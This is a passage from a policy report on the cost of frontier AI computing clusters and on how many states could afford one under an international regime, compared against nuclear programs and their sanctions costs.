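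### The price of an H100-equivalent

The last column of the table mostly reflects how much computing each chip does per watt, because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site. The newer Nvidia chips at Abilene do about 1.7 times as much computing per watt as those in the original Colossus, so the price of an H100-equivalent fell from $52,500 to about $31,000 in under two years.

New Carlisle looks expensive because its Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's latest chips. The $48,000 estimate is probably too high because it assumes the same price per watt for all chips, while Amazon, like Google, avoids Nvidia's profit margin by designing its own.

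Slow chips are a bigger problem for a buyer who can't get faster ones. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data, lists an Alibaba data center at Zhangbei in China with 213,000 H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules. Together they equal only 32,000 H100s. The site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $200,000 per H100-equivalent, more than six times the price at Abilene. This estimate again assumes a uniform price per watt, so it may be too high, since Alibaba may have paid much less per watt for inferior chips.

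China's cheaper construction doesn't make up for its slower chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction of a Chinese data center at about $6 million per MW, half of Epoch AI's figure for the United States. On a 1-gigawatt site, that would save roughly $6 billion out of $38 billion, or 16%.

Globaia's copy of the data from early September 2026 lists 13.9 million H100-equivalents at all operating sites, at a total cost of $502 billion. The average is $36,000 each, including older and less efficient chips. A buyer with access to the latest Nvidia chips in late 2026 should expect to pay between $31,000 and $36,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building.

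This is well below the $54,000 per chip used above to price Grok 4's training run, even though that figure excluded the building. The $54,000 was based on the price of just 16 chips. Pilz and colleagues' $7 billion for Colossus is only $35,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and networking, so xAI presumably got a large discount for buying 200,000. A state that had to buy in small batches through middlemen wouldn't get that discount.

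The next generation of AI data centers may cost more per gigawatt. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a Foxconn estimate that is 24% above Epoch AI's figure. The price of an H100-equivalent would still fall if the new chips did over 24% more work per watt.

### What the technology companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $224 billion on long-lasting assets such as servers and buildings (capital spending) in 2024, according to Quartz (2026), and $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*.

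After Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported first-quarter results in April 2026, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* put their combined spending plans for the year at up to $725 billion. Other outlets gave $650 billion or $670 billion, probably because the companies announce ranges and the $725 billion total uses the upper ends. By the third-quarter results, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $150 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. These add up to $745 billion, or about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project in its peak year.

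The $745 billion pays for many sites, so it does not mean that one frontier AI project costs six times as much as the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites worldwide, and a separate Epoch AI list includes more than fifteen for Google alone, some still under construction. Even the largest campus accounted for only a small part of one year's total.

Some sites serve more than one project. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the programming software company Cursor. Anthropic also runs its models at New Carlisle and at several other sites with different owners. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that a company does not necessarily use a whole data center for a single training run.

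Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that training once dominated spending on computing capacity, but that answering users' questions and supporting research now seem to be taking larger shares. It adds that reliable figures are hard to find.

Some of the money has little to do with AI computing. Amazon's budget includes warehouses, and Mint attributes a $5 billion increase in Alphabet's plan to its purchase of an energy company. A shortage has also made memory chips much more expensive, and part of Meta's budget increase in April covered rising component prices rather than extra capacity.

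OpenAI's plans are closer to a single developer's budget, though other companies pay much of the capital cost. Quartz reports that Stargate, OpenAI's program with Oracle and SoftBank, had about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity by May 2026 toward a target of 10 gigawatts, with cumulative investment estimated at more than $400 billion. According to Epoch AI, Oracle will own the hardware at most of the American sites and SoftBank at two, while OpenAI uses the capacity.

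At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 7 gigawatts would cost $266 billion, or less if the 7 gigawatts include power for cooling. The announced sum is larger, so it must allow for higher prices, later expansion or costs that Epoch AI doesn't count. It will also be spent over several years, on data centers that will serve hundreds of millions of users. A state that wanted one model for its own use could avoid most of that spending.

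### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

A government could also put a whole country's AI resources into one project. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the United States could achieve by the end of 2027 if it did so. They applied historical shares of GDP to the American economy of 2025. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% gives $122 billion a year. NASA's share at the height of Apollo, about 0.8%, gives $244 billion. (Apollo itself took only about half of NASA's share, by the Congressional Research Service's figures.)

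They then estimated the largest possible training run in two ways. One starts from the higher budget and the price of an H100:

1. Spending of $244 billion a year for three years comes to $732 billion, of which 80% goes on hardware.
2. Chips deliver 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the hardware is worth about $780 billion at the first year's prices.
3. An H100 performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price, or twice that with the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that developers now often use for training.
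4. Running all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The other method projects Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumes that the project gets nearly all the chips. Those sales average about $230 billion a year, on top of $99 billion of hardware already installed. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents and roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho's headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two methods' results. It is about what 27 million H100s could do in 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. A training run of that size would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and 400 times as much as Grok 4's.

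Later prices support the hardware estimate. Three years of sales plus the installed chips come to $789 billion, or $29,000 per H100-equivalent. That is slightly below Abilene's $31,000, which includes the cost of the building.

Three years of spending at $122 billion a year comes to $366 billion, which would buy about 12 million H100-equivalents at $31,000 each, not 27 million. By Berg and Ho's first method, halving the budget also halves the training run, to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 27 million figure corresponds to a budget nearly twice as large, so quoting it beside the Manhattan Project's share of GDP makes the AI project look much cheaper than it would be.

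Berg and Ho's estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts has a more serious problem. They start with the rated power of an H100 server, allow for cooling and more efficient future chips, and then multiply by 0.4 because the chips would run at 40% utilisation. But utilisation measures how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity is used, and a chip still draws much of its rated power while it waits for data.

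Without that multiplication, the requirement is 7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 gigawatts. Clusters built since then suggest this is about right or slightly low. Abilene needs 824 megawatts for 1.02 million H100-equivalents, and at that rate 27 million would need about 22 gigawatts before cooling. More efficient chips in 2027 would reduce that somewhat.

The correction hardly affects the project's cost. Berg and Ho price the generating capacity for 7.4 gigawatts at about $8 billion, so 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, compared with $790 billion for hardware. But the correction weakens their conclusion that power would limit the project less than chips would. They note that American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, which is enough to supply 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a government could split the run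 among several sites, but they set out to show that one site would be enough.

Berg and Ho assume ample political support and no war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. They don't account for how such large purchases would affect chip prices. They also note that tests at intermediate sizes take time that money can't easily shorten. Their estimate is best read as an upper limit on what the United States could do by 2027.

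They also found that combining the computing power American companies already had would have made the largest project four to five times bigger. That finding may matter more to a government with a large AI industry.

### Selling what the cluster produces

The four technology companies already spend about three times as much each year as the larger of Berg and Ho's two budgets. They can spend this much because they expect to earn it back from customers, while a bomb program has almost nothing to sell.

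AI clusters can earn back their cost quickly when chips are scarce. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month to rent about 325,000 chips in the Colossus data centers, according to Measured AI's newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 chips and cost $12.9 billion after an expansion. If the other 95,000 are like the first batch in Colossus 2, they cost about $8 billion, which brings the total to $21 billion. The rent would cover that in about 17 months, not counting electricity and other running costs. SpaceXAI can't count on 17 months of rent, because either side may end the agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

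The companies as a group are further from covering their spending with AI revenue. Microsoft's AI products had annualized revenue of $37 billion in April, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*, compared with planned capital spending of $175 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the equipment will earn money for several years. Google's cloud business took in $20 billion in the first quarter, 63% more than a year earlier. Meta has no cloud business, and its shares fell when it raised its spending plans. Even the companies with growing sales need to borrow. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports, and Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies' spending to exceed their available cash by about $163 billion in 2027.

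Revenue would help a forbidden project much less. The operators of a covert project can't sell access to a model they are hiding, though they might rent out some of the chips for lawful work. A defiant state could sell to its own companies and agencies, but it would probably lose most foreign customers to sanctions. The full cost, before any income, is therefore the safer basis for judging whether a state could pay.

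### Three budgets for a state

The table shows what three yearly budgets, ranging from one large building to a national effort, would buy at $31,000 to $36,000 per H100-equivalent if all the money went on the cluster. Each budget is in 2025 dollars and lasts four years, a reasonable working life for the chips.

| Yearly budget | Four-year total | H100-equivalents | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|---|
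| $1 billion | $4 billion | 110,000–130,000 | One building at Abilene ($3.9 billion) |
| $10 billion | $40 billion | 1.1–1.3 million | New Carlisle ($39.3 billion) |
| $120 billion | $480 billion | 13–15 million | All the sites in Epoch AI's September 2026 data ($502 billion) |

With **$1 billion a year**, 100,000 H100-equivalents is a more realistic number, because some of the money has to go on running costs and staff. They would cost $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion. Electricity adds about $50 million a year at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI uses for American data centers. That leaves $50 million to $180 million a year for staff and upkeep, enough for a small team but not a large one.

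A cluster of that size could complete a run like Grok 4's in about 100 days. It also falls within the earlier estimate of 62,000 to 146,000 H100s for such a project, including experiments. So $1 billion a year buys roughly enough computing power for a frontier project of mid-2025, if the researchers already know how to build such a model. It buys less than a tenth of the computing power Colossus 2 had in late 2026.

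**$10 billion a year** pays for one of the largest campuses of late 2026. A separate model by Epoch AI gives a similar figure of $8.5 billion a year for a 1-gigawatt American data center. This includes running costs, interest, and the capital cost spread over the life of the equipment. The annual cost rises to $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. It should be around $10 billion if they last four.

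Staff costs are extra, so a state would have to choose a site closer in size to Abilene than to Colossus 2. A site the size of Abilene, including its electricity, would leave about $1.7 billion a year of this budget. The budget will also fall behind the cost of the largest sites if they keep growing. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost $86 billion, or more than $21 billion a year over four years.

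**$120 billion a year** is the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of the economy, applied to today's American economy and rounded down. Over four years it would buy about as much capacity as all the operating sites Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 combined, and Epoch AI thinks its data cover a little under half of the world's AI computing. The price is the doubtful part of this estimate. A new buyer on that scale would compete with the companies for the same chips and push prices up, so $120 billion would probably buy somewhat less than the table suggests.

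The yearly figures apply only if a state can spread the cost evenly, as a company does by borrowing or by renting from someone who has borrowed. About $23 billion of Abilene's $31 billion went into buildings that opened in 2026. On the same timetable, a government that had to pay cash as its chips arrived could owe $30 billion in the peak year of a $40 billion campus, three times the yearly budget. It could lower the peak by adding one building at a time, but would then wait longer for a cluster large enough to train the model it wanted.

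## How many states could pay

Whether a state can afford a project depends on the size of its economy and the share of it that the government is willing to spend. The smallest economy that could carry a given budget is:

Required GDP = yearly budget ÷ share of GDP the state will spend

A state spending 0.4% of its GDP would need an economy of $250 billion to fund a project costing $1 billion a year. This section uses the three four-year budgets from the previous section. Roughly, $1 billion a year would pay for one building at Abilene, $10 billion a year for one large campus, and $120 billion a year for a national effort. The shares of GDP are taken from nuclear programs: the United States spent 0.4% in the Manhattan Project's peak year, the highest estimates for Pakistan are about 1%, and ICAN's estimate for North Korea is about 2%.

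### Counting economies

The table shows how many states have a 2026 GDP above each line, based on forecasts in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). It includes Taiwan but leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Puerto Rico, which have GDP figures but aren't states.

| Yearly budget | At 0.4% of GDP | At 1% of GDP | At 2% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 54 states (GDP above $250 billion) | 80 states ($100 billion) | 98 states ($50 billion) |
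| $10 billion | 10 states ($2.5 trillion) | 22 states ($1 trillion) | 37 states ($500 billion) |
| $120 billion | 1 state ($30 trillion) | 2 states ($12 trillion) | 2 states ($6 trillion) |

The number of states that could pay depends much more on the size of the project than on the government's determination. Making the budget ten times larger cuts the number of states in the first column from 54 to 10, while a fivefold increase in the share of GDP slightly less than doubles the number in the top row.

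Only the United States and China could pay for the largest project, because their economies are much larger than any other country's. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts their combined share of world output at more than 42%. Germany, the third-largest economy, would have to spend 2.2% of its GDP. The European Union's members together would need to spend only 0.5%, but they would have to agree on a joint project. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead the regime and have to enforce it, although they are also the only states that could break it on this scale.

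South Africa spent about 0.05% of its GDP on its nuclear weapons program in an average year. At that share, a state needs a $2 trillion economy to fund a $1 billion budget, and only 15 states have one. Only the United States and China could fund a $10 billion budget.

Some states are so close to a line that their place in the count means little.

| GDP line | Closest above (billions of dollars) | Closest below (billions of dollars) |
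|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Estonia (51), Latvia (53) | Bahrain (46), Nepal (46) |
| $100 billion | Lithuania (105), Belarus (108) | Panama (96), Tanzania (96) |
| $250 billion | Hungary (266), New Zealand (273) | Iraq (245), Ukraine (229) |
| $500 billion | Philippines (502), Bangladesh (506) | Denmark (499), South Africa (489) |
| $1 trillion | Taiwan (1,020), Poland (1,133) | Belgium (773), Argentina (768) |
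| $2.5 trillion | Brazil (2,655), Italy (2,702) | Canada (2,490), South Korea (2,246) |
| $6 trillion | China (21,546) | Germany (5,471) |

The budgets are in 2025 dollars and the GDP figures in 2026 dollars. Adjusting for 3% inflation would put Estonia, Taiwan, Bangladesh and the Philippines below their thresholds. The GDP figures are also forecasts, according to Minfin's *Світова економіка перевищить $128 трлн* (2026).

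More states are close to the $500 billion line than to any other. Moving it by up to 10% either way changes the count from 37 to between 33 and 41. The count is 33 using the World Bank's figures for 2025 with Taiwan added, so four states (Colombia, Malaysia, Bangladesh and the Philippines) seem to have crossed the line in a year.

Exchange rates cause some of this movement. Between April and October 2026, the IMF raised its forecast of Israel's GDP from about $720 billion to $747 billion, according to Globes' *ישראל נכנסה לראשונה ל־25 הכלכלות הגדולות בעולם* (2026). One extra percentage point of growth explains only about $7 billion of the increase, and most of the rest probably came from a stronger shekel. Israel's economy ranks 25th at market exchange rates but 50th at purchasing power parity. Exchange rates can therefore change what a state that imports its chips can afford, even if its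 output stays the same.

### When the bills arrive

The first table assumes that a government can spread the cost evenly over four years. But 0.4% was the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year, so the fairer comparison is with the AI project's most expensive year. If the project followed Abilene's timetable, that year would cost three times the yearly budget.

| Project | Peak-year bill | At 0.4% of GDP | At 1% of GDP | At 2% of GDP |
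|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year | $3 billion | 24 states | 52 states | 62 states |
| $10 billion a year | $30 billion | 2 states | 7 states | 16 states |

For the larger project, this removes more than half the states in every column. At 1%, the United States, China, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India and France remain, while Russia, Italy and Brazil drop out.

Governments with good credit can avoid most of this problem by borrowing, so the even-payment count suits a country like Canada. The peak-year count suits a country that lenders distrust, which likely includes any state under sanctions.

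### Counting military budgets

Military budgets provide a second test of which states could pay, because governments already collect this money and spend it on security. They can't simply redirect GDP, most of which belongs to households and companies. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks arms spending, lists the 40 largest military budgets of 2025 and gives figures for some smaller ones (SIPRI 2026).

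A state couldn't spend its whole military budget on an AI project. Blair and Brown put the typical nuclear share of military spending at 10%, which is a reasonable starting point for AI. The 30% they give for France at the height of its early program would be a demanding share.

| Yearly budget | Project takes 10% of military spending | Project takes 30% | Project takes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
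| $1 billion | 32 states | At least 41 | At least 44 |
| $10 billion | 4 states | 17 states | 32 states |
| $120 billion | None | 1 state | 3 states |

Some figures are given as "at least" because the list stops at 40 states, the last being Iraq at $6.4 billion. SIPRI also has no figure for the United Arab Emirates, which would surely belong in the top row.

A limit of 10% of military spending is stricter than the 0.4% of GDP in the first column of the GDP test. Military spending was 2.5% of world GDP in 2025, and a tenth of that is 0.25%. Only the United States, China, Russia and Germany could raise $10 billion a year from a tenth of their military budgets. No country could raise $120 billion, since a tenth of the American budget of $954 billion is about $95 billion.

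Nigeria shows why the second test is useful. Its GDP is forecast at $387 billion, so it is comfortably among the 54 states that could afford $1 billion a year by spending 0.4% of GDP. But it spent only $2.1 billion on its military in 2025, so the project would cost nearly half as much as its armed forces. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has a GDP above $100 billion and a military budget of $1.2 billion. A government in that position could pay for the project only by finding new revenue or making a large cut elsewhere.

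About 31 states pass both tests for the $1 billion project, which would take no more than 0.4% of their GDP and no more than a tenth of their military budgets. Ukraine passes only the military test. It spent 40% of GDP on its armed forces in 2025, but the war leaves little of that money for anything else.

Saudi Arabia, Israel, South Korea and Poland could each find $10 billion a year by using up to 30% of their military budgets, although all four have economies smaller than $2.5 trillion. Brazil has the tenth-largest economy, but $10 billion would be 42% of its military spending.

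### North Korea, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia

These three countries cover most of the range between a state that can barely pay and one that could pay easily. North Korea's figure is national income for 2025, and the others are GDP forecasts for 2026.

| | North Korea | Pakistan | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of economy (billions of dollars) | 34 | 450 | 1,343 |
| $1 billion a year | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
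| $10 billion a year | 30% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| $120 billion a year | 355% | 27% | 8.9% |

**North Korea** falls below every threshold in the first table. According to CNA's *North Korea growth topped 3% for third straight year in 2025* (2026), the Bank of Korea in Seoul estimates the country's national income at $33.8 billion, using intelligence and trade data because North Korea publishes no official statistics. The smallest project would cost 3% of that income, about one and a half times ICAN's estimate of the country's spending on nuclear weapons.

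North Korea could build the site cheaply with its own labour. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networking make up about 68% of the cost of an American site, so a $4 billion cluster contains $2.7 billion of hardware. Spread over four years, the hardware alone would take 2.0% of national income a year. That is close to the share ICAN estimates for the nuclear program, so it is conceivable that this government would spend it.

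Getting the foreign currency would be harder. Herald Business' *North Korea's economy grows at 3%-plus rate for 3rd straight year* (2026) reports exports of $470 million in 2025, led by processed feathers, wigs and toys, and imports of $2.66 billion. The hardware would cost as much as all of the country's imports that year, or nearly six times its recorded exports.

North Korea clearly has other income, because it imports more than five times what it exports. The recorded exports apparently leave out the weapons it sells to Russia, and the Bank of Korea says that earnings from troops sent there rose sharply. North Korea also steals cryptocurrency. The FBI attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 to North Korean hackers, and that sum would cover more than half the cost of the hardware. The smallest project therefore can't be ruled out on cost, but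 the $10 billion project is out of reach however North Korea's income is counted.

Pakistan could pay for the smallest project, which would cost $1 billion a year. That is less than the $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion ICAN estimates Pakistan spends on its nuclear arsenal, though it would be in addition to that spending. It is also 8% of Pakistan's military budget, which grew by 11% in 2025.

At 2.2% of Pakistan's GDP, only a little over the highest share in the table, the $10 billion project looks barely possible, and other figures make it look much less likely. It would take 84% of the military budget, or more than a fifth of federal tax revenue, which is only about a tenth of GDP. The hardware for a $40 billion campus would cost about $27 billion, but the central bank held roughly $16 billion in foreign reserves at the end of 2025, and the country was relying on an IMF loan program. Even the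 smallest project's hardware, at $2.7 billion, would take a sixth of those reserves.

**Saudi Arabia** could pay for the $10 billion project with 0.7% of its GDP, or 12% of its military spending. Its central bank holds around $450 billion in reserves, so importing $27 billion of hardware wouldn't strain them. If three-quarters of the cost fell in one year, that year's cost would be 2.2% of GDP, which is still manageable with reserves that large. The $120 billion project would cost almost one and a half times the country's military budget.

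South Korea is richer than Saudi Arabia and has a smaller military budget. The $10 billion project would take 0.45% of its GDP and 21% of its military spending. A count based on GDP doesn't measure industrial capacity. South Korea has large engineering companies and makes much of the memory used in AI chips, so it might build a good model sooner than Saudi Arabia would with the same money.

### Taxes, savings and staff

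GDP measures what an economy produces in a year, and a government's ability to pay can be much lower or much higher.

Tax collection explains much of the difference. SIPRI puts Russia's military spending in 2025 at 7.5% of GDP and 20% of government spending, which implies that the government spends about 37% of GDP. A project costing 1% of GDP would take less than 3% of the Russian budget, but a tenth of the budget in a country where the government collects and spends only 10% of GDP.

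GDP is misleading for a few countries. Ireland's GDP of $710 billion puts it well above the $500 billion line, but much of that is profit that foreign companies book there. The Irish statistics office publishes an adjusted measure of national income that is less than 60% of GDP, and by that measure Ireland falls below the line.

Large savings can let a state pay for a project that its GDP is far too small to support. Norway's GDP is $652 billion, so a project costing $120 billion a year would take 18% of it. But Norway's state investment fund is worth around $2 trillion, and a quarter of that would cover all four years. Norway strictly limits withdrawals from the fund and has no obvious reason to break its rules for this. The Gulf oil states also have large funds, and fewer people who could object to spending them this way.

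A government could pay the staff of a frontier AI project, because the numbers are small. GPT-4 had 284 contributors, compared with the 1,800 scientists and engineers in the UN experts' estimate for 100 warheads. After buying the cluster, the $1 billion project would have enough money left for 100 to 360 people at $500,000 each, if upkeep cost nothing.

The difficulty is finding people who have already trained a large model, since most of them work for a few companies and can choose where to live. An AI project that spent ten years training its own staff would be far behind when it started. There is no good count of the states that have such people, but the number is probably well below 54.

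### Electricity

Electricity is the limit that Epoch AI emphasises. Its *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centers will together need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. By its figures, 30 gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain.

These percentages are a poor measure of whether a country could power a single project. A separate Epoch AI estimate found that 30 gigawatts would run all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025, including their servers and cooling. Britain couldn't power all of those chips, but it might still be able to power one campus.

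The next table scales Epoch AI's comparison to the three budgets. It uses $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, including cooling.

| Yearly budget | Site power (gigawatts) | UK | France | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.13 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| $10 billion | 1.3 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $120 billion | 16 | 48% | 27% | 13% | 3% | 1% |

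Electricity doesn't rule out any large economy for the two smaller projects. A site the size of Microsoft's 3.3-gigawatt Fairwater, the largest planned site Epoch AI knew of, would take about 9% of Britain's power. Epoch AI considers that manageable for the country as a whole but hard to deliver to one small area. Electricity does limit which states could run the national project, which reinforces the result of the GDP count. Even Norway, which has the savings to pay for it, generates only about 18 gigawatts on average and would have to use almost 90% of that.

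Electricity is a tighter limit for poor countries. According to South Korean statistics, North Korea generated about 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, an average of just under 3 gigawatts. The smallest project would take nearly 5% of that. The country's thermal generation fell in 2025, according to Herald Business. Pakistan can't afford the $10 billion campus, but it has more generating capacity than it can use. In May 2025 its government set aside 2 gigawatts for Bitcoin mining and AI data centers, more than the campus would need.

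Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power needed by the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Colossus 2, including cooling, would use nearly 5% of Britain's average electricity output. After two more doublings, which would take 20 months at that rate, the largest site would use about 19%. A state can build gas turbines on the site, as Abilene's developers did, so a weak grid more often delays a project and raises its cost than makes it impossible.

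### What governments have actually spent

Most governments outside the United States and China have committed far less than $1 billion to frontier AI projects, although 54 states may be able to afford a project of that size and no regime forbids it.

| Government | Commitment | Yearly average (billions of dollars) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10.1 trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget | 7.0 | 0.3% |
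| United Kingdom | £1 billion for public AI computing by 2030, promised in June 2025 | 0.27 | 0.006% |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees over five years for its national AI program, approved in 2024 | 0.25 | 0.006% |
| Canada | C$926 million over five years for public AI computing, in the 2025 budget | 0.13 | 0.005% |

Britain and India could each spend $10 billion a year without exceeding 0.4% of GDP, and Canada almost could. Each has committed less than a fiftieth of that share. None of these commitments would pay for the $1 billion project, even if all the money went to one developer. All three governments plan to divide the computing among many universities and companies.

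South Korea is the exception, as it has come close to the Manhattan Project's peak share openly and in peacetime. But the 10.1 trillion won also pays for training workers and bringing AI into factories and public services, so only part of it would count towards a frontier AI project.

In February 2025, the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund, meant to combine public and private money, for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each site would get €4 billion or a little more, and would be about the same size and price as one building at Abilene. The European Union's most ambitious public plan would therefore give each site roughly what the $1 billion project buys.

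The Gulf states have bigger plans relative to their economies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, and Humain's chief executive spoke of building 1.9 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $57 billion, or about 0.8% of GDP a year over five years. The United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi the same month. The full campus would cost about $150 billion, or 23% of one year's GDP, though American companies are partners and would use much of the capacity. Both plans depend on the United States allowing exports of the chips.

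Even fewer countries have successful developers. The companies that train the most capable models are almost all American or Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company and does much of its computing elsewhere. France has Mistral AI, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, enough to cover the smallest budget for about two years. Canada has Cohere, several South Korean companies have trained large models with government help, and a state research institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the Falcon models. The French, Canadian, South Korean and Emirati developers have all trailed the best American ones. Perhaps half a dozen countries outside the United States and China have a team that has trained a large model and might try to train a better one, compared with 52 that could pay for the smallest project at 0.4% of GDP.

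More states could pay for a frontier AI project than have tried to build one, as was true of nuclear weapons, but the reasons are different. Most governments can rent a good model from an American company or download a Chinese one for free, so they have little reason to pay for their own. Their low spending is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under a regime, especially one that cut off their access to those models. It is better evidence of how soon they could act, because a government that has never paid for a large cluster or assembled a team would have to do both before its first training run, and a large enough GDP wouldn't make either much faster.

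## Estimates of the extra cost of secrecy and sanctions

The count of 54 states that could afford the smallest project is based on market prices for chips and normal trade. A state that broke a regime's rules might face sanctions, which could shrink its economy, and it might have to pay several times the market price for chips or be unable to buy any. Most of the evidence on sanctions comes from nuclear programs. The best evidence on chip prices comes from China, where traders sell Nvidia chips that the United States has banned from export.

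### What penalties cost North Korea, Iran and Pakistan

Scott Snyder, in *The Economic Costs of North Korean Nuclear Development*, estimated that the country's nuclear program would cost it more than $100 billion in trade by 2020. Snyder, a Korea specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared a North Korea that kept its weapons with one that gave them up and reformed its economy. He estimated the lost trade with South Korea and China separately:

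- **South Korea.** An economist in Seoul had projected how much trade would grow if North Korea became a normal economy. On that basis, Snyder expected yearly trade between the two Koreas to rise from about $2 billion to between $11 billion and $16 billion. The cumulative loss from refusing to disarm was about $50 billion.
- **China.** Snyder assumed that trade with a reformed North Korea would grow by 13% a year, which was a target set by officials in the neighbouring Chinese province of Jilin. Trade would then be up to $10 billion a year higher by 2020.

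The $100 billion is lost trade, not lost income. It includes both exports and imports, and North Korea would have had to pay for the imports. If it had gained ten cents from each dollar of trade (an invented figure), it would have lost $10 billion. That is still about six times the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses' highest estimate of the program's direct cost, $1.6 billion.

The comparison also counts some of the cost of refusing economic reform as a cost of the weapons. Snyder thought that some Chinese investors would put money into a reformed North Korea whether or not it disarmed. The South Korean half of the estimate is easier to attribute to the weapons, because the government in Seoul required disarmament before offering economic support. Both halves are projections, and the gap between the two futures may have become wider than Snyder projected, because North Korea's recorded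 trade was about $3.1 billion in 2025, well below its level when he was writing.

Iran's losses are larger, and they better illustrate what sanctions do to a country that trades heavily. The United States and Europe tightened sanctions on Iran's oil and banks in 2012. In April 2015 Jack Lew, then US Treasury Secretary, said that Iran's economy was 15% to 20% smaller than it would have been on its pre-2012 growth path. He put the lost oil revenue at more than $160 billion. In 2013 Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour had estimated for the Carnegie Endowment that Iran's nuclear program had cost well over $100 billion in lost oil revenue and foreign investment. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

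Lew's estimate assumes that Iran would otherwise have kept growing at its earlier rate. Poor economic management would probably have slowed growth anyway, and Lew was defending a negotiation that depended on sanctions having worked. Lost oil revenue also overstates the permanent loss, since Iran still had the unsold oil. But even if sanctions caused only a quarter of the shortfall Lew estimated, that quarter was about 4% to 5% of Iran's GDP, at least nine times the Manhattan Project's share of US GDP in its peak year.

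In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which under American law cut off most US aid to the country. The United States had planned to give about $564 million in the 1991 fiscal year, or around 1.2% of Pakistan's GDP. That is more than 20 times what A. Q. Khan claimed his enrichment laboratory spent in 1990.

If aid had continued at that rate until 2001, Pakistan would have received about $6 billion more. But Congress might have cut the aid anyway after the Soviet army left Afghanistan in 1989, because the United States had been generous mainly in return for Pakistan's help in fighting that army. Aid resumed after 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan again, even though Pakistan had openly tested nuclear weapons by then. The penalty therefore depended at least as much on American priorities as on Pakistan's actions.

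| Country | Direct program cost | Loss from penalties | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Up to $1.6 billion since the 1970s | Over $100 billion by 2020 | Trade volume, compared with reform and disarmament |
| Iran | No reliable total | Over $160 billion, 2012 to 2015 | Oil revenue, compared with unrestricted sales |
| Pakistan | $450 million requested in 1975 | $564 million in 1991 | One year of planned American aid |

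### Who pays for sanctions

Program cost excludes lost trade and aid, because a government doesn't have to pay for them. But it has to replace its own lost revenue, so oil sanctions hurt Iran's government more than a loss of private trade would have.

Most of the burden of sanctions falls on people who had no part in the decision. In Iran, inflation rose above 40% in 2013 and the currency lost more than half its value, which eroded wages and savings. Leaders can protect a favoured program from these effects because it is small compared with the economy. North Korea's rulers kept funding their nuclear program during food shortages. When Snyder wrote, sanctions had not decisively changed their calculations, and they had written the country's nuclear status into its constitution.

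For a rich trading state, sanctions could easily cost more than an AI project. The hypothetical state in the first section had a GDP of $500 billion and spent $8 billion on AI over two years. If sanctions made its economy 5% smaller, it would lose $25 billion a year, about three times the cost of the program. An elected government would find that loss hard to defend.

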